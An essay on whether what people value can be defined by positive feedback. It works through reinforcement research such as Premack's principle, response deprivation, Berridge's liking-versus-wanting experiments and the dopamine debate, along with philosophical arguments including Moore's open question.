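The Weak Law turned out to have many exceptions. Premack (1959) proposed a different rule in *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws*. An experimenter first measures how often an animal does each of two things when it is free to do them, which Premack calls the independent rate. He predicted that the chance to do the more frequent thing would reinforce the less frequent one, and never the other way round. On this view, whether something is a reinforcer depends on which behavior it is supposed to reinforce.

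He tested the idea on a monkey with a small door and a lever in its cage. When only one of them was available at a time, the monkey opened the door about 100 times in a session and pressed the lever about 50 times. When it had to press the lever to unlock the door, it pressed about 120 times. When it had to open the door to unlock the lever, it opened the door only about 80 times. So the door reinforced lever-pressing, but the lever did not reinforce opening the door. This was just one monkey, but it shows how the method works.

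In a larger experiment, Premack gave 33 first-grade children fifteen minutes with a pinball machine and a dispenser of small pieces of chocolate. About 61% of the children played more often than they ate. A few days later, he made half of these players eat a piece of chocolate before each turn at the machine, while the other half could play freely. He did the reverse with the eaters, half of whom had to play to eat.

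| Group | Average increase, preferred activity restricted | Average increase, preferred activity free |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 25.5 more pieces eaten | 5 more pieces eaten |
| Eaters | 9.4 more turns played | 2 more turns played |

One child ate 81 more pieces than before, which inflates the players' average, but the medians of 19 and 4 show the same pattern. Premack prompted some of the children to try the less preferred activity at the start, and he wanted better demonstrations with animals that can't understand instructions. Still, the experiment got children to eat by rewarding them with the chance to do something else, which reverses the textbook arrangement of using food as the reward.

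Premack found a similar reversal in rats. He arranged conditions so that the same rats were sometimes more likely to run in a wheel than to drink, and sometimes more likely to drink than to run. Each time, the more probable activity reinforced the less probable one.

This reversal alone does not refute the Weak Law, because Meehl always specified how long an animal had gone without the reward. He could say that water is a reinforcer for a thirsty rat but not for one that has drunk its fill. Premack's further work with monkeys is a clearer counterexample. *Reinforcement in Applied Settings* (Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan, 1991) reports his finding that access to the same object reinforced some of a monkey's responses but not others. Meehl said this kind of exception would refute the law.

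Although Premack undermined Meehl's law, his method gave Postman what he had asked for. The experimenter first measures the independent rate of each activity and then predicts which will reinforce the other. This prediction can fail, and it soon did.

### Why sums can be a reward for colouring

Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967), in *What Is the Necessary and Sufficient Condition for Reinforcement*, tested Premack's rule on students. They gave 39 of them a wheel to turn and a bar to press. In the first five minutes, 36 spent more time on the wheel. The experimenters then locked the wheel, and each press of the bar unlocked it for ten seconds. If Premack was right, these 36 students should have pressed the bar more than before.

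Fourteen of the 18 students who had pressed least pressed more under the new rule, but only 7 of the 18 who had pressed most did. Most of the frequent pressers could keep pressing as before and still get as much time on the wheel as they wanted. This suggested that the wheel became a reward only when a student would have had too little time on it without pressing more.

If so, a *less* preferred activity should also become a reward when it is scarce enough. In the next experiment, students had to turn the wheel ten times for each press of the bar. Twenty-one preferred the wheel but would have had to turn it more than before to get their usual number of presses. Sixteen of the 21 did turn it more, and the group's median rose from 323 eighth-turns to 695. They might have been filling the time they could no longer spend on the bar, so Eisenberger and colleagues told another group not to press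 it at all. Eight of these students had earlier used the bar and wheel in similar proportions, and all eight turned the wheel less.

William Timberlake and James Allison developed the idea in 1974 under the name "response deprivation". Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan give the condition for an activity to act as a reward:

I/C > O₁/O₂

I is the amount of the required activity a person must do, and C is the amount of the other activity this earns. O₁ and O₂ are the amounts of the required activity and the other activity, respectively, that the person does when free to choose. Suppose a girl who can do as she likes spends 40 minutes colouring and 10 minutes on sums.

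| Rule | I/C | O₁/O₂ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes of colouring earn 1 of sums | 8 | 4 | She colours more |
| 2 minutes of colouring earn 1 of sums | 2 | 4 | She doesn't colour more |
| 1 minute of sums earns 1 of colouring | 1 | 0.25 | She does more sums |
| 1 minute of sums earns 8 of colouring | 0.125 | 0.25 | She doesn't do more sums |

In the top row, her usual 40 minutes of colouring would earn only 5 minutes of sums, half what she would choose, so she colours more to make up the difference. In the bottom row, her usual 10 minutes of sums would earn 80 minutes of colouring, more than she wants, so colouring gives her no reason to do extra sums.

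The numbers are invented, but Konarski and colleagues tested the surprising prediction on schoolchildren in 1980. The children much preferred colouring to sums, yet they coloured more when they had to colour to get access to sums. Premack's rule is a special case, because he usually exchanged the two activities one for one. I/C is then 1, so the condition holds whenever the person prefers the activity offered as a reward.

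Timberlake and a colleague also changed the exchange rate between running and eating in rats without altering how hungry the animals were. When the new rate made food scarce during the session, the rats ran more, and when it made running scarce, they ate more. This result is harder for Meehl to account for than Premack's reversal, because the rats' hunger can't explain it.

Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan also cite a finding that thirsty rats, which often happened to drink just after running, didn't run more unless running gave them access to water. So a reward that follows an action by chance isn't enough to increase that action. A defender of the origin claim who says that a woman values something because it was "paired with reward" should check whether she had to do anything to get the reward, and whether she would have had plenty of it anyway.

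These findings make "reinforcer" a better scientific term, since experimenters can now predict reinforcement before they see it, but a worse definition of value. If valuing an activity means that it reinforces what one does, then the girl values sums when she has to colour for eight minutes to earn one minute of them, and stops valuing them when she only has to colour for two. It would be very strange if her teacher could change what she values just by changing how long she has to colour.

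A defender could say that the girl valued sums all along, as her free choice of ten minutes shows, and that the rule only revealed this. That seems right, but it defines valuing by what people freely choose rather than by feedback. A reward theorist like Schroeder has a better reply, that sums were always a small reward for the girl but in some arrangements she already had enough of them. This is plausible, but it works only if neuroscientists can detect the learning signal in her brain without relying on changes in her behavior.

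### The circle between happiness and desire

Two commenters ran into the same problem in a discussion of *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)*, the essay about pills that simulate the joy of discovery. The first defined happiness as positive feedback that people get when they believe their strongest desires are being fulfilled. Unlike pleasure, this feedback builds slowly and lasts for a while. He added that people may not know all their desires or how strong they are.

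The second asked how anyone could then measure a desire. If the only way is to see how happy a person becomes when it is fulfilled, he said, the argument is circular, because the theory is that fulfilled desires make people happy and the evidence that a person desired something is that it made them happy.

The first commenter could also explain away any awkward case. If getting what you wanted makes you less happy, he said, then either you had stopped wanting it or other, stronger desires were thwarted. Both do happen. But suppose the chess player wins her club championship after years of trying and feels flat. If the only evidence that she had stopped wanting to win is that winning didn't make her happy, then the commenter is making the same mistake Thorndike made about the click, because her disappointment can never count against the theory.

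When challenged, the first commenter proposed measuring desires by behaviour, so that the strongest desire is the one that prevails, given what the person believes. That is the right kind of answer, because what someone does beforehand is separate from how she feels afterwards. The critic replied that fulfilling a desire would then mean only succeeding at whatever you had chosen to do. Many people bitterly regret things they never attempted, and it would be bizarre to tell them they can't have wanted to do them. The first commenter said that they did want to, but that a competing desire, such as avoiding embarrassment, was stronger.

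This reply risks reintroducing the circularity elsewhere. If a woman means to go running but stays on the sofa, we can always say she had a stronger desire to stay. We need some evidence for that desire besides her staying. The critic suggested that she might just be lazy, and he didn't think laziness was a desire for anything.

We can avoid the circularity by measuring the desire before it is fulfilled, by what the person will give up for it in several different situations, and then measuring happiness separately. In the week before the championship, a friend could note whether the chess player turns down a weekend in Rome in order to play, pays for lessons she can barely afford, and gets up early to practise. If she does all three, the friend has good evidence that she wants to win, even without knowing how winning will make her feel. He could also list her other strong desires and check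 later whether anything thwarted them. After the final she would rate her happiness, as the gamblers did in Rutledge and colleagues' experiments.

If the theory is right, winners who wanted to win more should generally become happier, controlling for how happy they were before and what else happened to them that week. If the winners who gave up the most feel no better than those who entered on a whim, that counts against the theory. Its defenders couldn't then explain the result by saying that the disappointed winners can't have wanted to win.

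Response deprivation complicates this measure, because how hard a person will work for something depends on how much of it she already has. Someone who plays chess every evening may refuse to cross the street for one more game, though she loves chess as much as anyone in the club. The friend should therefore compare people who are equally short of what they want, or find out how much each would choose if they didn't have to work for it. A brain signal might eventually provide another measure, if wanting and pleasure turn out to have their own signals.

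The critic also offered counterexamples. He said that people are happier when they have earned a success, even if they would rather not have had to earn it. He added that hard work that fails, deserved punishment, and smiling against their will also make people happy. He gave no evidence for these claims, but they could be tested with an independent measure of desire. Without one, the first commenter could always say that people secretly desire hard work and punishment.

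He could also define a desire as whatever makes a person happy when it is fulfilled. That would be legitimate in itself, as is defining force by acceleration. But fulfilled desires would then make people happy by definition, and we would have to discover which things make them happy. The word "desire" would also lose most of its ordinary connection with what people try to get.

### When "people value what gives them positive feedback" could be false

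The claim that people value what gives them positive feedback is a truism if the same behaviour is the evidence for both the valuing and the feedback. Suppose that "she values chess" means that a chess player keeps playing, and "chess gives her positive feedback" means that something about chess keeps her playing. The claim is then true of her, and equally true of a man who keeps biting his nails, and it would remain true whatever either of them did next.

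It could be false if the two halves have separate evidence. We might judge what she values by what she says after careful thought and by what she gives up for it. We might identify positive feedback by whether access to something strengthens other behaviour when she would otherwise get less of it than she would choose. The sentence then amounts to two predictions, and each has a different kind of counterexample:

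- **Whatever gives people positive feedback, they value.** The man who badly wants heroin but thinks it worthless is a counterexample.
- **Whatever people value gives them positive feedback.** A woman may care that her grandchildren do well after her death and change her will for their sake. She will not be there when it happens, so the event itself can't reinforce anything she does. A defender can reply, as Garson does about world peace, that *thinking* about it rewards her, but then has to show that these thoughts can strengthen other behaviour too.

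So the first prediction is false as a universal rule, though it may be true of most things that most people enjoy. The second is still open only if its defenders commit to a test of the thoughts they appeal to.

The origin claim, that people came to value things *because* of feedback, resembles the Strong Law of Effect. To refute it, a critic would need an example of someone who came to value something without any reward that could have taught them to. Suppose a man reads one book about slaughterhouses and never eats meat again. A defender could point to his friends' approval, or to his relief at no longer feeling guilty. These are reasonable explanations if approval and relief also strengthen other things he does. But if the defender's only evidence for the relief is that the man gave up meat, citing it just restates what he did.

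No experiment can refute the definition claim, because it is a decision about how to use a word, but it can still be a bad decision. Physicists keep their definition of force because it fits into general laws, whether or not it matches what people ordinarily mean by "force". A definition of value as positive feedback should likewise fit into general laws, or else match what people mean when they say they value something. It does neither very well. Whether an activity acts as positive feedback can depend on the exchange rate, and the definition counts heroin among the values of a man who despises it.

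## Whether pleasure, wanting and learning are one signal

When a hungry man eats a warm roll, he enjoys it, wants another, and becomes more likely to return to the same bakery. "Positive feedback" strictly refers only to the last of these effects, the strengthening of behaviour, but hardly anyone would believe that valuing something is merely having one's habits strengthened by it. Defining what people value by positive feedback sounds plausible because people assume that one signal produces all three effects, so that whatever strengthens behaviour also feels good and attracts them. If one effect can occur without the others, a defender of the definition has to say which of them valuing consists in.

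Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, lists the same three functions of reward and calls them closely interwoven. Experimenters can test for learning by checking whether an animal repeats whatever led to the reward, and for wanting by measuring how hard it works for the reward or what it gives up to get it. Pleasure is much harder to measure. A racing heart or wide pupils can accompany many emotions, and Schultz says we do not know what animals feel.

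Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, use facial reactions to taste as a measure of pleasure. Babies make different faces at sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. An experimenter can put the liquid into a rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat reacts without having to seek it out.

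Berridge and Robinson call this reaction "liking" and the pull towards a reward "wanting", in quotation marks because they think both can occur without conscious feeling. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment in which thirsty people saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Compared with people who saw neutral faces, those who saw happy ones poured and drank more of a fruit drink and would pay more for it, while those who saw angry ones did the opposite. The faces didn't change how people rated their own mood. This is good evidence that a picture people don't notice can change how much they want something. It is weaker evidence for unfelt pleasure, because the faces may have affected only how attractive the drink was.

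### The "pleasure area"

In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner reported that rats would work to receive electrical stimulation in certain parts of the brain. According to Shizgal's *On the neural computation of utility*, rats will run uphill over hurdles and cross an electrified grid for this stimulation. They will give up their only chance to eat that day for it, and choose it over water even when very thirsty. They also don't tire of it as they do of food. The first newspaper report announced the discovery of a "pleasure area", and Olds used similar phrases in his scientific writing.

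Hurdles, grids and missed meals all measure wanting and learning, so the pleasure was an inference. The inference is easy to understand, because if a person gave up dinner for something every night, we would assume she loved it.

Shizgal thinks the stimulation imitates a signal for how much something is worth, without information about what it is. The rat learns that the lever delivers something valuable but can't tell whether it is food, water or something else. He accepts that people may experience such a signal as pleasure, but thinks it can also guide action without awareness.

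A free burst of brain stimulation excites a rat only if the rat expects more, so the current doesn't simply make its legs move. Shizgal describes a rat that gets a free burst at the start of a runway and then races to a lever at the far end for more. After the experimenter disconnects the lever, the rat still gets the free burst, but within a few trials it sniffs around, lies down and yawns instead of running.

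Berridge and Elliot Valenstein tested the pleasure explanation more directly. Electrically stimulating the lateral hypothalamus makes rats eat eagerly, and rats will usually also work for the stimulation. If they ate because the stimulation made food taste better, they should have licked more when food touched their tongues. They didn't, and if anything they gaped more. Morphine and some tranquillizers do increase both eating and licking, so the test can detect increased liking.

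Berridge and Robinson conclude that the electrode produced wanting without liking, which seems right about the food. But facial reactions to a taste can't show whether the stimulation itself was pleasant, so the experiment doesn't prove that Olds's rats felt no pleasure.

### From the juice to the light

Many of the neurons involved in brain stimulation release dopamine, and for years researchers thought dopamine produced pleasure. Roy Wise proposed that drugs that block dopamine take the enjoyment out of food, sex and everything associated with them. He later withdrew the idea, but by then journalists were calling dopamine the brain's pleasure neurotransmitter.

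Schultz's recordings from single dopamine neurons in monkeys are evidence against the view that the firing of these neurons is pleasure. At first the neurons fired when a tasty liquid reached the monkey's mouth. Schultz and his colleagues then repeatedly turned on a light before giving the liquid. Eventually the neurons fired at the light and often stopped responding to the liquid. If their firing were pleasure, it should have been strongest while the monkey was drinking.

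The temporal-difference rule predicts this pattern because the error moves from the reward to whatever cue predicts it, as it did with Tomasik's cookie. Schultz therefore interprets the signal as a prediction error.

Berridge and Robinson think the timing is also compatible with other explanations. A light that means juice may be attractive or even pleasant, and the neurons could be signalling either of these. Some of the monkeys had also done the task 10,000 to 30,000 times, so their drinking may have become largely automatic. Dopamine neurons can also become harder to excite just after a burst, which might help to explain why they don't respond when the juice comes. To decide between these explanations, researchers had to remove the dopamine and test which functions remained.

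### Rats that liked sugar and would not eat

Berridge and Robinson injected 28 rats with a poison that destroys dopamine neurons. Rats treated this way can still walk, chew and swallow, but they will starve next to a bowl of food. Twelve of the 28 refused all food throughout the experiment, and the researchers kept them alive with liquid food through a stomach tube. Eight of the twelve had lost more than 98% of the dopamine in a large brain region called the neostriatum. Three had lost more than 99% both there and in the nucleus accumbens, a smaller region closely associated with reward.

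The researchers then put sugar solution into the rats' mouths and filmed their faces. The rats licked about as much as healthy ones, and they licked more when the solution was stronger. By this measure, they liked sugar as much as ever.

The faces of rats without dopamine still reflected what the forebrain had learned, so their licking was not only a reflex. Berridge and Robinson gave these rats a new taste that they liked and followed it with a drug that made them ill. The rats began to gape at the taste, just as healthy rats did. Rats still make some of these faces after surgeons have disconnected the forebrain, but learning then no longer changes them. A tranquillizer also made the rats without dopamine lick more at tastes, as it normally does.

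Berridge and Robinson concluded that rats need dopamine for wanting, but not for liking or for learning new likes and dislikes. The evidence about wanting and liking is strong, although the most severely affected group had only three rats. The evidence about learning is narrower. The rats learned that a taste was bad, but they did not learn to do anything for a reward, which is hard to test in animals that won't seek food. The experiment therefore provides much weaker evidence that wanting is separate from the strengthening of behaviour.

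Later research supports the separation of liking from wanting. *Reconceptualizing anhedonia* reviews studies in which changing dopamine did not reliably change liking in animals or people, but did change how hard animals would work for a reward. Berridge and Robinson's more recent *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction* attributes wanting to large and robust brain systems and liking to smaller, more fragile ones. In their theory, addiction is mainly an excess of wanting.

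Some people with Parkinson's disease seem to show this excess. They lose dopamine neurons, and the usual treatment, levodopa, helps the brain make more dopamine. A few patients take far more levodopa than their doctors prescribe and continue even when it harms them. In 2006 Andrew Evans and colleagues scanned eight such patients and eight others with Parkinson's after a dose of levodopa. The compulsive users released more dopamine in the part of the brain that includes the nucleus accumbens. The amount was related to how much they said they wanted the drug, but not to how much they said they liked it. This is what Berridge and Robinson's theory predicts, but sixteen patients are very few, and a correlation can't show that the extra dopamine caused the craving.

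### The salt lever

In all these cases, the animal or person had at some point got something good from what they wanted. In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) studied wanting without any such earlier experience.

Researchers put each of twelve rats in a chamber where a metal lever sometimes slid out of the wall while a sound played. A pump then sent salt water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. Pressing the lever did nothing, and the salt water came whatever the rat did. Healthy rats find this taste disgusting. The rats in the experiment soon turned away from the lever when it appeared, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall. A second lever preceded sugar, and the rats approached and nibbled it. A third lever predicted nothing, and they ignored it.

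After at least fifty pairings, the experimenters injected the rats overnight with two drugs that imitate a severe sodium shortage, a state the rats had never been in before. The next day the salt lever slid out again, but no salt followed.

The rats went to the lever at once. They grasped, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Most also began to make licking movements near the end of the lever's appearances, as if they already liked the taste. They treated the sugar lever as before and continued to ignore the third lever.

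The experimenters gave the rats the salt again only after this test. The rats then licked at it about forty times as much as they ever had. Several days later, when their sodium was back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, although they had not tasted such strong salt since the day of the shortage.

The simple learning rule can't explain this. Suppose the disgusting taste counts as r = −1 and α is 0.5. After fifty pairings, V is almost exactly −1. The injections don't give the rats any new experience of salt, so V is still −1 when the lever next appears. Under this rule, the rats should have avoided the lever at first and changed their behaviour gradually as they discovered that salt now tasted good.

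Robinson and Berridge use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), in which the animal's present state changes the pull of a cue:

pull = (r + log κ) + γV(next)

Here r is the value the rat has learned and κ represents its bodily state. When κ is 1, log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If the shortage raises κ to 10, log κ is about 2.3. If r is −1 and the rat expects no further reward, the pull changes from −1 to about 1.3 without any learning.

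This describes the change well but doesn't explain why it was specific to salt. If the shortage added 2.3 to every cue, the third lever, with a learned value of 0, would have become more attractive than the salt lever, but the rats ignored it. So κ has to apply only to cues for salt, and seeing the salt lever has to make the rat's brain retrieve something specific about saltiness. Robinson and Berridge agree, and think the rats remembered the taste itself and their brains then gave the remembered taste a new value.

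A reward theorist can get a similar result by changing what counts as reward. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* gives a standard learning agent a measure of how far its body is from balance. Suppose the ideal sodium level is 100 and a drink adds 10. A rat at 100 moves from 0 to 10 units away from the ideal, so the drink is worth −10. A rat at 80 moves from 20 to 10 units away, so the same drink is worth +10. But a rat that has stored only a value of −10 for the lever would still avoid it. For this approach to explain the salt lever, the rat must also predict the taste and recalculate its value.

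### What is left of the claim about past feedback

The salt experiment refutes one version of the origin claim, that a learned cue can attract an animal only if something rewarding has followed it. The salt lever attracted animals even though it had a long history of only bad feedback.

This finding doesn't refute the broader idea that learned motives grow from innate ones. A rat short of sodium doesn't have to learn to like salt. It had learned that the lever comes before a salty taste, which it could learn while hating the taste, and its innate need for sodium supplied the motivation. The rats may have expected something good, but no past reward had taught them to. A defender of the broader idea can therefore still say that learned motives depend on what an animal is disposed to find rewarding, but must give up the claim that the reward has to have already happened.

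The rats may have learned before the experiment that salty things are good when they are short of sodium, and then applied that lesson to the lever. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* points out that they may have been slightly short of sodium at times while growing up, and that their ordinary food was probably a little salty. The post's author thinks an innate circuit is more likely but says the learning explanation is worth checking. Robinson and Berridge also acknowledge that experience with the sugar lever may have taught the rats that a lever can be attractive.

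Approaching a cue is also different from having a goal. In Balleine and Dickinson's experiments with sugar, rats often had to taste a food again before its new value affected what they did to get it. Robinson and Berridge mention similar results with salt, and suggest that a distinctive cue lets the new value affect behavior without another taste.

*Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* describes, in simplified form, a 1983 experiment by Dickinson and a colleague that shows how easily approach can be mistaken for pursuit of a goal. Rats could drink salt water behind one door and plain water behind another. For half of them, pressing a lever opened the salt-water door, and the plain-water door opened by itself. For the rest, this was reversed. The experimenters then made the rats short of sodium, sealed the doors and disconnected the lever. Both groups pressed the lever more than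 they would have with normal sodium levels, but they pressed it equally often. If the rats had been pressing to get salt, those whose lever used to produce it should have pressed more. The chamber seems to have reminded all the rats of salt, which made them more active in general.

The salt lever experiment shows that an animal can suddenly be drawn to something without past positive feedback, but not that it has acquired a new terminal goal. The human goals in this debate, such as playing chess well or helping the homeless, are even further from what the experiment tested.

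It isn't certain that dopamine produced the attraction either. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found more activity in dopamine-related regions when the lever appeared during the shortage. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not change rats' appetite for salt. That experiment concerned salt itself, not a cue for it, so the two results may be compatible. Robinson and Berridge's behavioural result will remain more secure than their explanation of it until someone blocks dopamine while the salt lever appears.

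### The dispute over dopamine

Schultz and Berridge agree that dopamine isn't simply pleasure, but disagree about what it does. Schultz argues that it carries a prediction error, which changes what the animal expects next time. Berridge argues that it gives a cue "incentive salience", meaning the cue grabs attention and attracts the animal now.

Schultz objects that incentive salience accounts for approach but not learning, and so conflicts with later evidence that dopamine acts as a teaching signal. He thinks the idea reflects an early misreading of the recordings. Dopamine neurons can respond quickly to a stimulus, and researchers at first took this initial response for a signal about attention. They later distinguished it from the part of the response that depends on value. His account may explain why the idea once looked attractive, but it doesn't explain how the rats came to want the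 salt lever before they could learn that salt was good.

A third group of researchers thinks dopamine helps animals work out causes. Their theory is called ANCCR ("adjusted net contingency for causal relations"). In ANCCR, when something important happens, the animal looks back for what might have caused it, whereas in a prediction-error model it looks forward from a cue to the reward. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes the proposed dopamine signal as one of causal association rather than prediction error. In ANCCR, the memory of earlier events also fades more slowly when rewards are further apart.

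Evidence published in 2025 and 2026 has left all three ideas plausible. Some of the best support for prediction error comes from *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning*. The researchers used light to activate certain neurons in the nucleus accumbens of mice and measured how much dopamine followed. They tried seven patterns, including steady pulses of different lengths and strengths, a rising ramp and a falling one. Because a temporal-difference error responds mostly to changes in value, a steady input should produce a burst of dopamine when it starts and a dip when it stops. The researchers report that dopamine followed the temporal-difference calculation. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because they controlled the input.

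*Nucleus accumbens dopamine release reflects Bayesian inference during instrumental learning* describes mice choosing between two options, where the better option changed without warning. In the models that best matched both the mice's choices and their dopamine release, the mice kept updating the probability that each option was currently the better one. On this account, dopamine still signals a prediction error, but the prediction comes from what the mouse infers about which option is better, not just from a running average of past rewards.

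*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* reports a result that favours ANCCR. In the standard model, as soon as a dog's estimate for the bell is 0.875, an unexpected bell should produce an error of 0.875, and the absence of food afterwards an error of −0.875. So the burst at the cue and the dip at a missing reward should develop together. In the experiment, the burst appeared after about 25 unrewarded trials, but the dip only after about 107. ANCCR predicts such a delay because it implies that a missing reward means nothing to the animal until it has learned the connection between cue and reward well enough. The researchers acknowledge that a prediction-error model could also fit if animals learn *when* a reward is due only after learning *that* it is due.

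When a result in this dispute fits one theory, supporters of the other can often adjust their account to explain it. *Mesolimbic dopamine ramps reflect environmental timescales* finds that whether dopamine rises gradually as a reward approaches depends on the time between trials. The paper considers ANCCR the simplest explanation but grants that other theories might accommodate the finding. Qian and colleagues reported that extra rewards weaken an animal's response to a cue more when they arrive unannounced than when another cue precedes them, which they took as evidence against ANCCR. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as alike, so that the second cue kept the response to the first from weakening as much.

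There is strong evidence that dopamine carries something close to a prediction error in some circuits. But a signal like this can also have other effects, and dopamine may both drive learning and make cues attractive. Nobody has shown that one quantity explains all of dopamine's effects. This matters for the reward theory of desire because Schroeder and Pober rely on the dopamine system to identify what people want. If dopamine mainly makes cues attractive, or marks events whose causes are worth finding, the system may still be important to desire, but not because its output is the reward-learning signal their theories describe.

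### Choosing one of the three

A defender of the definition claim can reply that all this evidence comes from unusual cases. Healthy people who like bread usually want it when they are hungry and learn where to get it. Researchers had to use poison, electrodes or an artificial shortage of salt to separate pleasure, wanting and learning in rats.

Pleasure, wanting and learning usually occur together, so it makes sense to keep using the single word "reward" in ordinary conversation. But they can separate in everyday life, as they do for a man who checks his phone every few minutes and hardly ever enjoys what he finds. People argue most about what someone really values when she craves something she doesn't enjoy, or enjoys something she never gets round to doing. A definition of value that works only when the three effects agree can't settle those arguments.

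The better reply is to choose one effect. Three of the cases above and one new case show what follows from that choice. In the new case, a woman visits her father in a nursing home every Saturday. He no longer recognizes her, and she dreads going and feels miserable while she is there, but she thinks it is important that someone sits with him.

| Case | Valuing is liking | Valuing is being attracted | Valuing is having one's behaviour strengthened |
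|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar, for a rat without dopamine | Valued | Not valued | Unknown |
| The salt lever, when a rat short of sodium first sees it | Valued by most rats | Valued | Not valued |
| Extra levodopa, for a compulsive user who doesn't enjoy it | Not valued | Valued | Probably valued |
| Visits to her father, for the daughter | Not valued | Not valued | Not valued |

If valuing is liking, the definition implies what most people would want to say about the levodopa case. But the definition then no longer depends on feedback. The rats without dopamine liked sugar but did nothing to get more, so liking can occur without affecting what an animal seeks. The defender would be defining value as pleasure, an old view that gains nothing from the psychology of learning.

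If valuing something means being attracted to it, a patient can value tablets he wishes he could leave alone, and an injection can give a rat a new value overnight. A defender of this view might accept that for rats, but it's hard to accept for people, because becoming very hungry before lunch doesn't change a person's values.

The third choice fits the words "positive feedback" best. It also makes what a person values depend on her history, though the salt lever shows that attraction need not depend on history in that way. It would count the tablets as valued if taking them has strengthened the habit, however little the patient likes them.

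The defender could instead require pleasure, wanting and learning together. That would exclude the tablets and still include the warm roll. But a man with untreated Parkinson's disease might love listening to Schubert and no longer be able to bring himself to put a record on. Under this definition, he stopped valuing the music when he lost his dopamine, which seems wrong.

None of these choices covers the daughter's case. Berridge distinguishes the pull of a reward from what he calls cognitive desire, the ordinary kind with a goal in mind, and notes that the two can conflict. The daughter has the goal without the pull. A defender can look for a hidden reward, such as her relief when the visit ends, but that relief comes as she leaves, so it should strengthen leaving more than visiting.

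## Whether being rewarded by something is a reason to value it

The daughter gets no reward from visiting her father, yet she thinks she has good reason to go. The justification claim concerns people in the opposite position, such as a man who plays slot machines every evening. The machines have strengthened his habit as reliably as sugar strengthens a rat's lever-pressing, and according to the claim, this gives him some reason to play again tonight.

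The other participant in the 2025 LessWrong thread denied that being rewarded by something is any reason to value it. They thought it prudent to resist or work around anything you notice that could change you in ways you didn't decide on, including emotions. They saw "no reason at all to keep doing it" in the fact that evolution built people to seek certain feelings, or that someone has always sought them. People can change how they behave, and the participant thought people's decisions had, in some sense, more legitimacy than evolution or habit.

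The participant also thought the usual defence of seeking good feelings was circular. The gambler plays because he craves it, but the craving came from playing, so if he had never walked into the arcade, he would have no reason to go. The participant didn't deny that happiness is among the things people value, but rejected the idea that a tendency to pursue something can justify pursuing it.

That conclusion seems right, but asking what reasons someone would have if they had never started would also rule out many good reasons, because they depend on having started something. The chess player would have no reason to study rook endings if she had never learned the game, and a father would have no special reason to go to a particular girl's school concert if he had never had a daughter. The gambler differs from the chess player because he can say nothing in favor of the machines except that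 they draw him back, while she can show a stranger what she values in the game, such as a position that looks lost but isn't.

The participant cautioned that their advice holds only if a person's own decisions don't go more wrong than evolution did, and called this an important trap. A person could easily make this mistake with pain. It is an evolved influence that nobody chose, so the advice would seem to favour working around it, but people born unable to feel pain burn themselves and break bones without noticing.

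The essay *Against maximizing happiness* compares such feelings to school grades, with part of the brain grading a person's progress towards their goals. Grades are useful evidence of learning, but a school that aims only at high grades will teach to the test. On this view, people can treat feedback as evidence, sometimes poor evidence, that something is worth pursuing, without always acting on it. The comparison works well for the gambler's thrill but less well for a migraine, which seems bad in itself, whatever it indicates about the sufferer's goals.

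### Knowing by feeling

A hedonist can argue from the experience of a migraine without appealing to evolution. A woman with a migraine feels that it is bad without having to infer this from the fact that her ancestors survived by avoiding such states. She would feel the same even if she believed that someone had built her last week. The philosopher Neil Sinhababu argues that we can tell that pleasure is good by attending to it, just as we can tell that an experience of lemon yellow is bright.

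The hedonist's best answer is that pleasure is worth seeking because of what it is like, not because people already seek it. This avoids circular reasoning, but it no longer uses positive feedback to define what is valuable. The heroin addicts who pressed a lever thousands of times for morphine they rated as worthless were getting strong positive feedback, yet by this argument, that feedback had no value. A pleasure that had no effect on later behaviour would also be just as good as one that did.

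A critic can reply that by attending to her pleasure, the woman eating chocolate may learn only that she likes it very much, and that "this is good" is a further judgement. Natural selection would have led her to make that judgement about sugar whether or not it was true. The hedonist can answer that an agony that seems awful to the person having it *is* awful for them. This is very convincing for a migraine but less so for the small buzz of a £2 win. It also gives the gambler some reason to play if he enjoys it, though his need to pay the rent can easily outweigh it. And even if people can feel that pleasure is good, they can't feel that it is the only good thing.

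### Moore's open question

An argument in the philosopher G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903) challenges the claim that "good" simply means "gives positive feedback". Moore proposed taking any definition of "good", finding something that fits it, and asking whether that thing is good. If the definition gave the meaning of the word, the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore thought the question remained open for every definition anyone had offered.

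The question "Slot machines give this man positive feedback, but are they good?" is open. He can wonder about it, and his wife can answer "no" without misusing English. Replacing feedback with pleasure doesn't help, since people can also wonder whether it is good to enjoy a rival's humiliation. Moore also considered a subtler definition, that the good is what we desire to desire. It relies on second-order desires, like those that could exclude heroin from an addict's values. But he replied that we can still ask whether it is good to desire to desire something.

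This objection differs from the charge that the definition is empty. A writer can avoid Moore's open question argument by stipulating that "good" means "gives positive feedback", which makes it true by definition that whatever gives positive feedback is good. But a gambler who hears that slot machines are "good" in this sense learns nothing about whether to play.

The standard reply to Moore's open question argument is that two words can refer to the same thing even if nobody could tell this from their meanings, as "water" and "H₂O" do. Moore's question tests what people mean, so it can't rule out a discovery that value is positive feedback.

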